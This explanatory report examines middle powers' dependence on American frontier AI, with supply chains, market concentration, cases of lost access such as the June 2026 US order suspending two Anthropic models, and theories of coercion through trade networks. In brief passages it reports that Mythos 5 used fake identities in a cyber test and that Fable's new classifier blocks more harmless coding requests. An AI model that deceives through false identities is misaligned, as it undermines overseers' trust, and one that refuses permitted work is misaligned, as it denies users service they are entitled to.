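# Dependence on foreign frontier AI: supply disruption, coercion and fallback capacity

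## What a country relies on when it uses foreign frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and very few countries make one. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). A ministry in Ottawa or a hospital in Lisbon that wants the best model on the market almost always gets it from an American provider (a company that develops a frontier model and sells access to it). The debate about this dependence mostly concerns middle powers, which are states with substantial resources but no frontier provider of their own, usually US allies.

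These states risk a cut-off, which is a whole or partial loss of access to a foreign model. The cause may be a government order or a fire in a data centre. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control directive led the American provider Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts.

### Hosted access and weights

A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of learned numbers. Inference, as distinct from training, means running the model to answer a request. Specialised chips do this by calculating a response from the request and the weights. Compute means these chips and the data centres that house them.

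Most frontier providers keep their weights private and sell hosted access. The customer sends text over the internet to computers owned by the provider or a cloud company, which run the model and send back the answer. The customer keeps only the answer, and the provider can end access remotely. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines. Nobody can revoke a downloaded copy, which *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from Rhodium Group, gives as one reason for the appeal of these models after the June shutdown. The London think tank Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models "significantly better" for middle powers than reliance on foreign proprietary ones, though it still counts as dependence.

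A country that downloads a foreign model may still depend on others for the machines to run it. A small language model runs on an ordinary computer, but a large one needs powerful servers or the cloud, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). If a ministry runs a downloaded Chinese model on rented American servers, it no longer relies on the Chinese developer for access, but the American provider can still cut it off.

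### The chain behind one request

When a doctor at the hospital in Lisbon asks an AI assistant to summarise a patient's notes, several companies help produce the summary. More than one government has authority over those companies.

The hospital probably bought the program from a software firm that has an account with a cloud company, a business that rents out computers over the network. The account is the easiest part of this chain to close, and closing it takes minutes. Every request carries a digital key, and requests fail once the cloud company cancels that key. Commercial contracts ordinarily allow suspension for non-payment or misuse. The law of the company's home country overrides the contract, so an American cloud company has to stop serving a customer if the US government puts that customer under sanctions.

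Next the request reaches the model. The provider holds the weights and decides which models to offer, to whom and for what. It can withdraw a model from one country or the whole world within hours, and US export-control law can oblige it to. It can also refuse one kind of request while the rest of the service keeps running. Rhodium Group describes how this happened to Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts model weights for download. After detecting a breach of its systems, Hugging Face turned to proprietary models through their commercial interfaces. Safety guardrails blocked its requests, even though no government had issued an order and no account had been closed. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own machines and contained the attack.

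The model's weights may run in a data centre in Portugal or in Virginia, but the location matters less than one might expect. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and separates where a firm has its headquarters from where it operates. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position through its firms and four on its soil. Neither a firm's headquarters nor its local operations give a government control by themselves. Portuguese police could seal an American-owned data centre outside Lisbon, but they could not easily make it work, because the operator's engineers abroad can lock local users out within hours and the operator answers to American law.

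Orders to stop service come from export-control and sanctions law. The CLOUD Act of 2018, the US statute that Europeans cite most often here, lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that a cloud law proposed by the European Commission in June 2026 would set standards for sensitive government work that no US provider can legally meet because of that act. A hospital may well worry about foreign officials reading its patients' notes, but a demand for that data would not stop the hospital from using a US model to summarise them.

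Of the things a country relies on to use foreign frontier AI, chips would take the longest to disrupt. The American firm Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Two South Korean firms make roughly 85 percent of the specialised memory used with these chips. US export rules cover much of this trade, including some equipment that foreign manufacturers build with American technology. But the rules can only block new shipments, and chips already installed keep working for years. The rules are also hard to enforce. Washington has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into the country in 2024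 and 2025. US policymakers are now looking for ways to verify where a chip physically is.

A country that loses its chip licences can keep using the chips it has but cannot expand its computing capacity. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robotics, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings considers it exposed to US jurisdiction for that reason. This exposure mainly affects building and replacing the cluster, because a new export rule would not by itself stop machines that are already running.

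Finally, the hospital relies on updates. With hosted access, the provider improves and retires models on its own schedule, so the hospital receives better versions without asking but sometimes loses one it had tested and liked. A downloaded model stays the same until somebody installs a newer version, and the developer may not release one. Some Chinese developers already require commercial users above a revenue threshold to negotiate a separate licence, and Rhodium Group expects that Beijing may become less willing to encourage open releases as the models grow more dangerous. Losing updates has no immediate effect, but a year later the hospital has an old model with flaws that nobody is fixing.

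The links in this chain that can be cut fastest are generally the easiest to replace. Someone can close the hospital supplier's account in minutes, but the supplier can open another within days if its software works with a second model. Losing access to new chips takes far longer to cause harm and is far harder to remedy. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that owning every layer is "structurally infeasible for almost any country", since the choke points run from minerals and energy to models and skilled people. A government can choose which links to control, but it will still depend on other countries for the rest.

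### How concentrated the supply is

Replacing a link requires another supplier, and the number available depends on what is counted. South Korea's science ministry, in figures that Brookings cites, credits the United States with 59 notable AI models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. Rhodium Group counts 45 American and 31 Chinese models for the same year and finds no third country in double digits. Both counts overstate the choice of suppliers, because a notable model need not be close to the frontier. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, every model that advanced the frontier since 2023 was American, with Chinese models trailing by three to fourteen months. The United States and China also account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Poleg that covers one database of notable models up to August 2026.

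According to Rhodium Group, Chinese developers accounted for 41 percent of model downloads on Hugging Face in 2025 and American developers for 31 percent. A country that switches from hosted American models to open-weight ones is therefore likely to end up with a Chinese model.

The location and ownership of AI compute need separate figures. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the industry research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate dates from October 2026 and uses customs records. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power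 of one widely used Nvidia chip. The 72 and 71 percent figures are close by coincidence, since some of those companies' machines are in Europe and Asia. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so the chips' owner is often another company that can interrupt the service.

Data on other countries are poor. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart of estimates for 2025–26 from the bank MUFG, puts the European Union's share of frontier compute at less than 5 percent, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. The customs-based estimate for China is lower, at 10 percent, but the two estimates use different methods, so the gap does not show that China lost ground. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their own figures for China, which draw on similar data, as lower bounds.

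Cloud services are somewhat less lopsided. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, of which Amazon took 26 percent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Alibaba, the largest Chinese company, had 4 percent. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* defines the category to include rented infrastructure, development platforms and hosted private clouds, so it covers a great deal of ordinary computing as well as AI. In Europe, the same three American companies held 70 percent of a market worth €61 billion in 2024. European firms' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025).

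### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Market shares are a better guide to how widely a cut-off would be felt than to how long the harm would last. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish between sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a disruption harms a country before it has changed any policy in response. Vulnerability is how much harm continues after the country has adjusted as well as it can, including the burden of adjusting.

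Suppose two countries use the same American model in their hospitals and tax offices, and losing it costs each of them €10 million a day in undone work. (The numbers are invented.) The first country built its software to work with other models, has tested an open-weight one and has machines to run it on. After three weeks its daily loss has fallen to €1.5 million, including the cost of the replacement. The second country built everything around one provider's product and owns few suitable chips. Its staff go back to doing part of the work by hand, and its loss settles at €8 million a day. The two countries have the same sensitivity, because they lose the same amount on the day of the cut-off, but over a year the first loses about €730 million and the second almost €3 billion.

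Whether a country can switch also depends on why it lost the model. A contract with a second American provider is good protection if the first goes bankrupt or has a technical failure, but not if a US order covers both. A government that has signed with three American providers may therefore overestimate its protection against the cut-off it fears most, since a single order could cover all three.

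Whether a weaker model is an adequate substitute also depends on the task. A slightly weaker model may summarise patient notes well but be of little use against an attacker who has the best one. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop, says that the distinction between uses that need frontier AI and uses for which "good enough" AI will do is critical and often unresolved. Until a government has worked out which of its own services need frontier AI, it can estimate its sensitivity from usage data but can only guess at its vulnerability.

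### The comparison with oil

Keohane and Nye, writing a few years after the 1973 Arab oil embargo, used oil as an example. If two countries import the same share of their petroleum, but only one can turn to domestic supplies at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. It is natural to think of AI in the same way, and the idea of a national reserve comes partly from this comparison.

Countries can protect themselves against an oil cutoff more easily than against the loss of hosted AI access. They can stockpile oil, and members of the International Energy Agency commit to holding stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. They can also buy from dozens of exporters whose crude is interchangeable, with some difficulty at the refinery. In 1973 oil companies softened the embargo by rerouting cargoes from other producers. Hosted access can't be stockpiled, since a hospital can't produce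 next month's patient summaries before it has seen the patients. Switching suppliers offers little protection either, because nearly all the sellers of the most capable models are subject to the same government.

A country can store model weights, and they have one advantage over oil, which is that using them does not deplete them. The same file can serve for 90 days or ten years, and a second copy costs almost nothing. But a model downloaded last year falls further behind the frontier with each new release, whereas crude oil from 1990 burns as well as it ever did. This hardly matters for the patient notes, but it may matter within months for finding software flaws before an attacker does. A stored model also needs chips to run. Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly keep strategic inventories of chips as well. These would be closer to an oil reserve, though they too would become outdated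 as newer chips were released.

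## How access has been withdrawn so far

The fallback capacity a country should keep depends on how access is lost in practice. Since 2024, users have lost foreign AI models, or the office and cloud software around them, in five ways: (1) a government orders the provider to stop; (2) a government asks without issuing an order, and the provider complies; (3) the provider decides for its own reasons to drop certain customers; (4) the provider cuts off a customer to comply with sanctions, which may come from a government other than its own; or (5) an outage interrupts the service.

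Only once has a government order taken frontier models away from every user abroad. That happened in June 2026 and lasted eighteen days.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, mainly against requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them, could use it.

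The order arrived three days later, at 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

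Anthropic then switched both models off for everybody, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Users typically sign up for a hosted model with an email address and a form. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the form does not ask for nationality and that a cheap commercial service can disguise a user's location. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer in San Francisco is still a foreign national.

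Customers had no warning. *License to model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, which would have set the deadline at 6:51 pm. But in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the software developer Willison reports still having access at 9:01 pm and then running a script that greeted the model about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Either Anthropic missed the deadline by about three hours or the deadline was looser than HSF Kramer reports. The error message directed users to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, which stayed on sale along with the company's other models.

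The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was necessary. It followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. He said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws. It later tested several other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If that is right, the shutdown denied attackers nothing they could not get from other models, but Anthropic ran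 the test itself.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Others suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or surveillance, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. Foreign customers lost access to the models even though they had no part in either dispute.

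### How customers coped

Most customers had a substitute the same evening, because Opus 4.8 still worked. They also had little to undo, since Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and few organisations rebuild their software around a new model that quickly. A model that a hospital had tested and relied on for a year would be much harder to replace, so a similar order could probably cause more disruption than the June one did.

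Some customers may not have known that they were using Fable, because software can adopt a provider's newest model automatically or reach it through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to find every integration that could call the two models and check what each one fell back on. Clients then had to disable or reroute each integration and check whether contracts, data rules or their own validation procedures allowed the replacement. This might take an afternoon for a sales tool, but a hospital that has to validate any model before staff use it on patient notes would need longer, even with Opus 4.8 available immediately.

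Security teams complained most. Companies with early access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test defences, and Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). On Sunday 14 June more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Legion, a legal technology company, went to court on 23 June, alleging that the loss of access for its Canadian teams had significantly harmed its business.

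Many of the loudest complaints thus came from American companies, although the order was about foreigners. Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones, so foreign customers had influential allies in Washington who wanted the same outcome. Rozenshtein adds that the government also had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Both pressures would be weaker if a provider could apply an order to foreigners alone. HSF Kramer reports that during the shutdown Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality. If providers start checking nationality routinely, a later order could leave American users unaffected and last longer.

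### The return of the two models

Access came back in two steps, beginning with Americans. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, including many of the largest US firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). A Portuguese engineer at a listed American bank could therefore use Mythos again, but the Portuguese government could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Lutnick's letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also let him change the list "at any time".

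*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that a second letter ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, eighteen days after the first order. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to be restored separately, which Anthropic promised would happen as soon as possible.

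Fable returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to detect dangerous requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also stopped harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Users abroad had no say in this change. Most of them probably noticed only that the model refused more often and passed their requests to Opus 4.8.

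Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government, none of which gives foreign customers notice of any future suspension. Before releasing models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give designated government partners expanded access to test the models and their safeguards. It would quickly notify the government of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and set aside staff and significant compute for joint research. It would also work with competitors and the government towards a shared, voluntary security standard. The commitments look like part of the settlement, because Lutnick's letter of 26 June had already cited a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases.

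### An "is informed" letter

Export controls usually work through published rules and lists, which take months to write. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations also give BIS a much faster tool, the "is informed" letter. BIS uses it to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for the exports the letter describes. There is no public notice or comment period. Kessler told the House committee that these letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications involve. A single department can therefore impose a licence requirement within a day.

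Lawyers guessed at once that Commerce had used this tool, and Bloomberg confirmed it by publishing the letter on 16 June. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. This one covered access to a model and applied to every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes both the control on the models and the control on access to them as unprecedented. A year earlier, in May 2025, the same administration had announced that it would rescind a rule that put model weights on the control list, saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation.

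The letter's legal basis was much narrower than its reach. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Portugal and Canada are not among those countries. The letter also cited a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

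It is doubtful that export control law covers a hosted model at all. The rules cover sending a technology abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. But a person who uses Fable gets only its answers, not its weights. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if existing law plainly covered it.

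Commerce's best reply is that access to a model does leak some of the technology, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the rules explicitly exclude the version of ordinary software that a computer runs from deemed exports, even though an engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology, but the June letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

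This legal weakness does little to protect foreign customers, such as a hospital in Lisbon. Legion sued eleven days after the shutdown, and Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later. Even a winning lawsuit would have come too late to prevent most of the interruption. Providers may also prefer not to sue. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may get a company better results than litigation, and Kessler told Congress that developers have now seen that his bureau can restrict who gets a model.

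### Requests, and who among the allies gets in

A government with that power can often limit access just by asking. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review, in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

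When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, customers kept access to the older models while they waited for the new one. Such a delay matters most to people who defend computer networks, because an attacker may get a comparable model first.

Allied governments faced this problem with Mythos. US agencies, including the National Security Agency, were testing it for cyber defence and digital espionage. European institutions also asked for access, but at first only a few countries could evaluate it. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only the UK. Evaluators measure what a model can do, often on test systems, while defenders run it on their country's own networks and fix the flaws it finds. So even the UK's early access does not show that British ministries were using Mythos to defend their networks.

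Glasswing's international partners waited longest. When Anthropic announced the end of the export controls on 30 June, it said it was still coordinating with the US government over Mythos access for the wider group, domestic and foreign. By then it no longer needed a licence to supply them. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme now require government approval. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute this. Either way, an ally that wants the most capable cyber models has to persuade American officials as well as the company that sells them.

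### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, usually before release, and it helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that the institute's early access depends on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The companies can therefore stop providing it without breaking any law.

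In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. This was the first time it had excluded the institute from testing a frontier system before launch, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). In July the institute had reported that Mythos 5 used fake identities in a cyber test, but Anthropic did not link the exclusion to that finding. Its announcement said only that a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

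A more likely explanation came out on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it had the same policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

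Accounts differ on how firm the instruction was. Politico's sources described a request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which summarises reporting by the Telegraph and the Guardian, says the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), which carries Reuters' summary of the same Telegraph report, says the decision "requested" it. "Request" is the safer word because it fits the account from inside the administration and nobody has produced a legal order. The difference mattered little for the institute because Anthropic complied.

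The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the decision. By Butcher's account, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this behind the scenes. The exclusion had lasted about a month from the release of Mythos 5.1. British hospitals and ministries lost no service in that time. The institute could test the three September models once they were on public sale, but it had lost the chance to find dangerous capabilities before anyone could misuse them. Britain had been among the few allies with early access to Mythos, but its testers lost their place within months.

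### Bans that companies choose

Providers also cut off customers without any government asking them to. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers in China and other places where it did not officially offer its service to say that it would block their traffic from 9 July. Many had been reaching its models through intermediaries or by disguising their locations. They had about two weeks to move, and Chinese AI companies competed for them by offering discounts and help with switching. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said that its offer to customers in China had not changed, so they could still get access through Microsoft.

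In September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in regions it does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a private hospital in Lisbon with a majority owner in Shanghai would be barred regardless of Portugal's relations with Washington. Anthropic's stated reason was that authoritarian governments can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

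Commercial rivalry can also lead a supplier to withdraw access. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Its customers in all countries had to use other models or their own Anthropic accounts.

These bans are easier to plan for than a government order. A provider usually states whom it excludes, and an excluded customer can go to a competitor, because one company's policy does not bind the others. The bans also tend to last. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic set an end date, so an affected customer needs a permanent replacement.

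### Sanctions and the Microsoft cases

Two cases from 2025 show how sanctions work through a provider. Both involved email and office software rather than frontier models, but customers reach hosted AI through the same kind of account.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's investigations of Israel. The Associated Press reported in May, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft says that it never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both accounts have one person losing access, but they differ over who made the decision. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's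 office software with a German open-source package, which suggests that it did not want to rely on a disconnection affecting only one official.

The other case followed European sanctions, not American ones. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns just over 49 percent. Four days later Nayara's staff lost access to their Microsoft email and messaging. Nayara argued in the Delhi High Court that neither US nor Indian law required Microsoft to cut off the service, and that Nayara had paid in full for its licences. Microsoft restored the service about a week after the cut-off and said it was talking to the European Union about keeping it running.

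Microsoft, an American provider, cut off an Indian company over European rules, then quickly reversed its decision. Large providers have to follow the law in each of the dozens of countries where they do business, so a customer can lose access because of laws outside the provider's home country. Microsoft's quick reversal also suggests that the rules left it some room for judgement. A provider with a cautious legal department can cut off a customer that the law might have allowed it to keep.

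### Failures and retirements

The most common interruptions have no political cause. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. An automated system had left an address record blank for a database that many other Amazon services rely on. The outage affected British banks, the UK tax authority and the AI search company Perplexity. ChatGPT had a partial outage of more than ten hours on 10 June 2025. Such failures come without notice and can affect millions of people, but they end within a day or so because the provider loses money every hour its service is down.

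Providers also retire models that people still use. On 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and paying subscribers had it back within days. Developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API never lost access. No large frontier provider has yet gone bankrupt, but a bankruptcy would be worse, since there might be nobody left to run the model.

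### Intended targets and bystanders

When users lose access, the error message doesn't tell them whether someone meant to harm them, but the intent affects what their government can do next. The sanctions on Khan were a response to the court's own work, and the request about the AI Security Institute named a British government body, even if the official reason was a general policy of testing at home first. Whether or not either case amounts to coercion, both institutions knew whom to approach and what the disagreement was about. Britain lobbied and regained its access.

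The June shutdown formally covered all foreigners, but the dispute was between the US government and Anthropic, and the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in hostile states. Hospitals and ministries in allied countries were bystanders. So was India in the Nayara case, where the EU was trying to reduce Russia's oil income. A bystander government has less to negotiate about because nobody wants anything from it, so it has to wait for others to settle, which took eighteen days in June.

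| Route and case | Notice to users | Duration | Breadth | Apparent motive | Aimed at the user's government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None; one user lost access 4 hours 38 minutes after the letter | 18 days; 14 for listed US organisations using Mythos 5 | Two newest models, all users worldwide | Fear of misuse in cyberattacks; some suspected a grudge against Anthropic | No, allies were bystanders |
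| US request: GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Announced before the full launch | No end date at first | One new model, everyone outside a small approved group | Security review | No |
| US request: UK AI Security Institute, September 2026 | None in public | About a month | Early access for one agency | Securing US systems first | Yes, at one of its agencies |
| Company ban by location: OpenAI, 2024 | About two weeks | No end date | Developers in China and other unsupported places | Enforcing the company's own limits on where it sells | No |
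| Company ban by ownership: Anthropic, 2025 | None | No end date | Majority-owned subsidiaries worldwide | Fear that foreign states control the customer | Indirectly, at governments such as China's |
| Commercial rivalry: Windsurf, 2025 | Less than five days | No end date at first | One company and its customers | Reported takeover by a competitor | No |
| US sanctions: International Criminal Court, 2025 | Sanctions in February, loss reported in May | No end date | One official; Microsoft denies suspending the court | Punishing the court's investigations | Yes, at an international court |
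| EU sanctions: Nayara Energy, 2025 | Four days after the sanctions | About a week | One company | Reducing Russia's oil income | No, India was a bystander |
| Technical failure: Amazon, October 2025 | None | About 15 hours | Many services in many countries | None | No |
| Retirement: GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | Days, for paying users | One model in one product | Moving users to a newer model | No |

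## When control over access becomes coercion

Coercion means threatening or imposing a loss to make another government change its conduct. The June 2026 shutdown doesn't meet that definition, because Washington asked nothing of the allied governments whose citizens lost access. But many Europeans took it as a warning. Euronews (2026) suggested that Trump may have proved that Washington can shut allies and enemies alike out of a technology overnight. If the US government can cut allies off incidentally, it can presumably also do so deliberately, or threaten to. Whether such a threat would work depends on conditions that trade scholars have studied since the 1940s.

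### Hirschman on trade and influence

Germany gained great influence over its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe during the 1930s, largely by trading with them. The economist Albert Hirschman set out to explain how in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He separated two effects of trade on power. The supply effect is that a country grows stronger from the goods it imports. The influence effect is that its partners come to depend on the trade, so the country can use its ability to interrupt that trade to put pressure on them.

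This kind of influence requires unequal dependence. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. A halt to that trade would have ruined exporters across Bulgaria but hardly affected Germany. Dependence also creates political pressure within the dependent country. Bulgarian farmers who sold to Germany wanted a government that got on with Germany, even when Germany had made no threat. Hospitals and software firms that rely on American models would have a similar reason to urge their government to settle a dispute with Washington.

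Eichengreen says in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* that other economists rarely cited the book for decades. Some now test its predictions with modern data. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes work by Ernest Liu and David Yang, who measure how much pressure a country could exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They find that China has outsized influence and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

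That result seems to conflict with the alarm about American AI. But Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger estimate in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that US power relies on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing. Hosted AI is more like banking than manufacturing in that customers reach it through accounts that a company can close in minutes.

### Networks with a hub

Hirschman compared pairs of countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at the networks that carry money and data between many countries. These networks often become centralised without anybody planning it, because newcomers prefer to join where everyone else already is. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries the messages that banks use to arrange payments. Its founders wanted something faster and safer than telex. About 500 firms used it in 1977, and some 11,000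 institutions in more than 200 countries did by 2016. Almost every international bank now needs it.

A government with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponised interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

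Farrell and Newman argue that a government can use a hub for coercion only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use that jurisdiction. The European Union had jurisdiction over SWIFT but no equivalent of the US Treasury office that runs sanctions, so it could control SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously. The oil market doesn't meet the jurisdiction requirement because it has many sellers and no single point of control.

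In 2019 they thought the United States did not meet the second condition when it came to the internet. American agencies could collect enormous amounts of data from US technology companies, but they lacked the institutions to make those companies cut other countries off. Several administrations had also believed that open networks served American interests better.

Hosted frontier AI now appears to meet both conditions. The leading providers are American, and in June one letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic stop serving every foreigner within hours. Downloaded open-weight models avoid this chokepoint because their requests don't pass through a hub.

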